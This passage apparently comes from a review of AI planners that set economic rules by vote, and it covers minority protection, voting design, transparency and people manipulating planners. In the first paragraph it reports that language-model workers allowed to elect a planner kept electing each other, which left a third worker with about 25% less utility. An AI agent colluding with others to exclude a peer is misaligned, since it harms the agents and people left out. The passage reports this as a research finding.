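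In Democratic AI, something close to plan D failed because head players could stop contributing. Their economic power, rather than the voting rule, protected them, so a minority with nothing to withhold would lack that protection. The same danger appeared when Karten and colleagues let language-model workers elect the planner. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a tyranny of the majority and suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's goal.

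Putting the goal to a vote also leaves researchers to decide who votes, what the options are and how to count the votes. The players in Democratic AI came from crowdsourcing sites in the UK and the US. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that such votes are a limited form of democracy, with no deliberation or elected representatives. They suggest choosing participants more carefully, using better voting rules, and perhaps having language models help people discuss their disagreements.

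People may also want things that measures of total income and equality don't capture. In the common-pool study, players kept slightly more under the retrained planner than under the simple formula, but they judged the formula fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but were deliberately vague about the learned planner, describing only its goal.

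Such vagueness matters more outside an experiment, where people may not know that a planner exists. McKee and colleagues note that a planner that recommends connections can be less visible than a robot but just as influential. Players in their experiment could reject each recommendation, but that is a weak safeguard if nobody can see the pattern behind the recommendations. They suggest that people should also be able to opt out of a planner altogether.

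Openness can also make a planner easier to manipulate. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know a planner will learn from their behaviour may act differently to influence the result, much as an agent can exaggerate its preferences to attract larger payments. A planner that has finished learning avoids this problem, but people can still exploit a rule they understand. Under the common-pool formula, for example, players knew that a full pool would bring offers to everyone, however little they had returned. They still kept about as much in total as players under the original learned planner, so explaining the rule did not noticeably harm the group.
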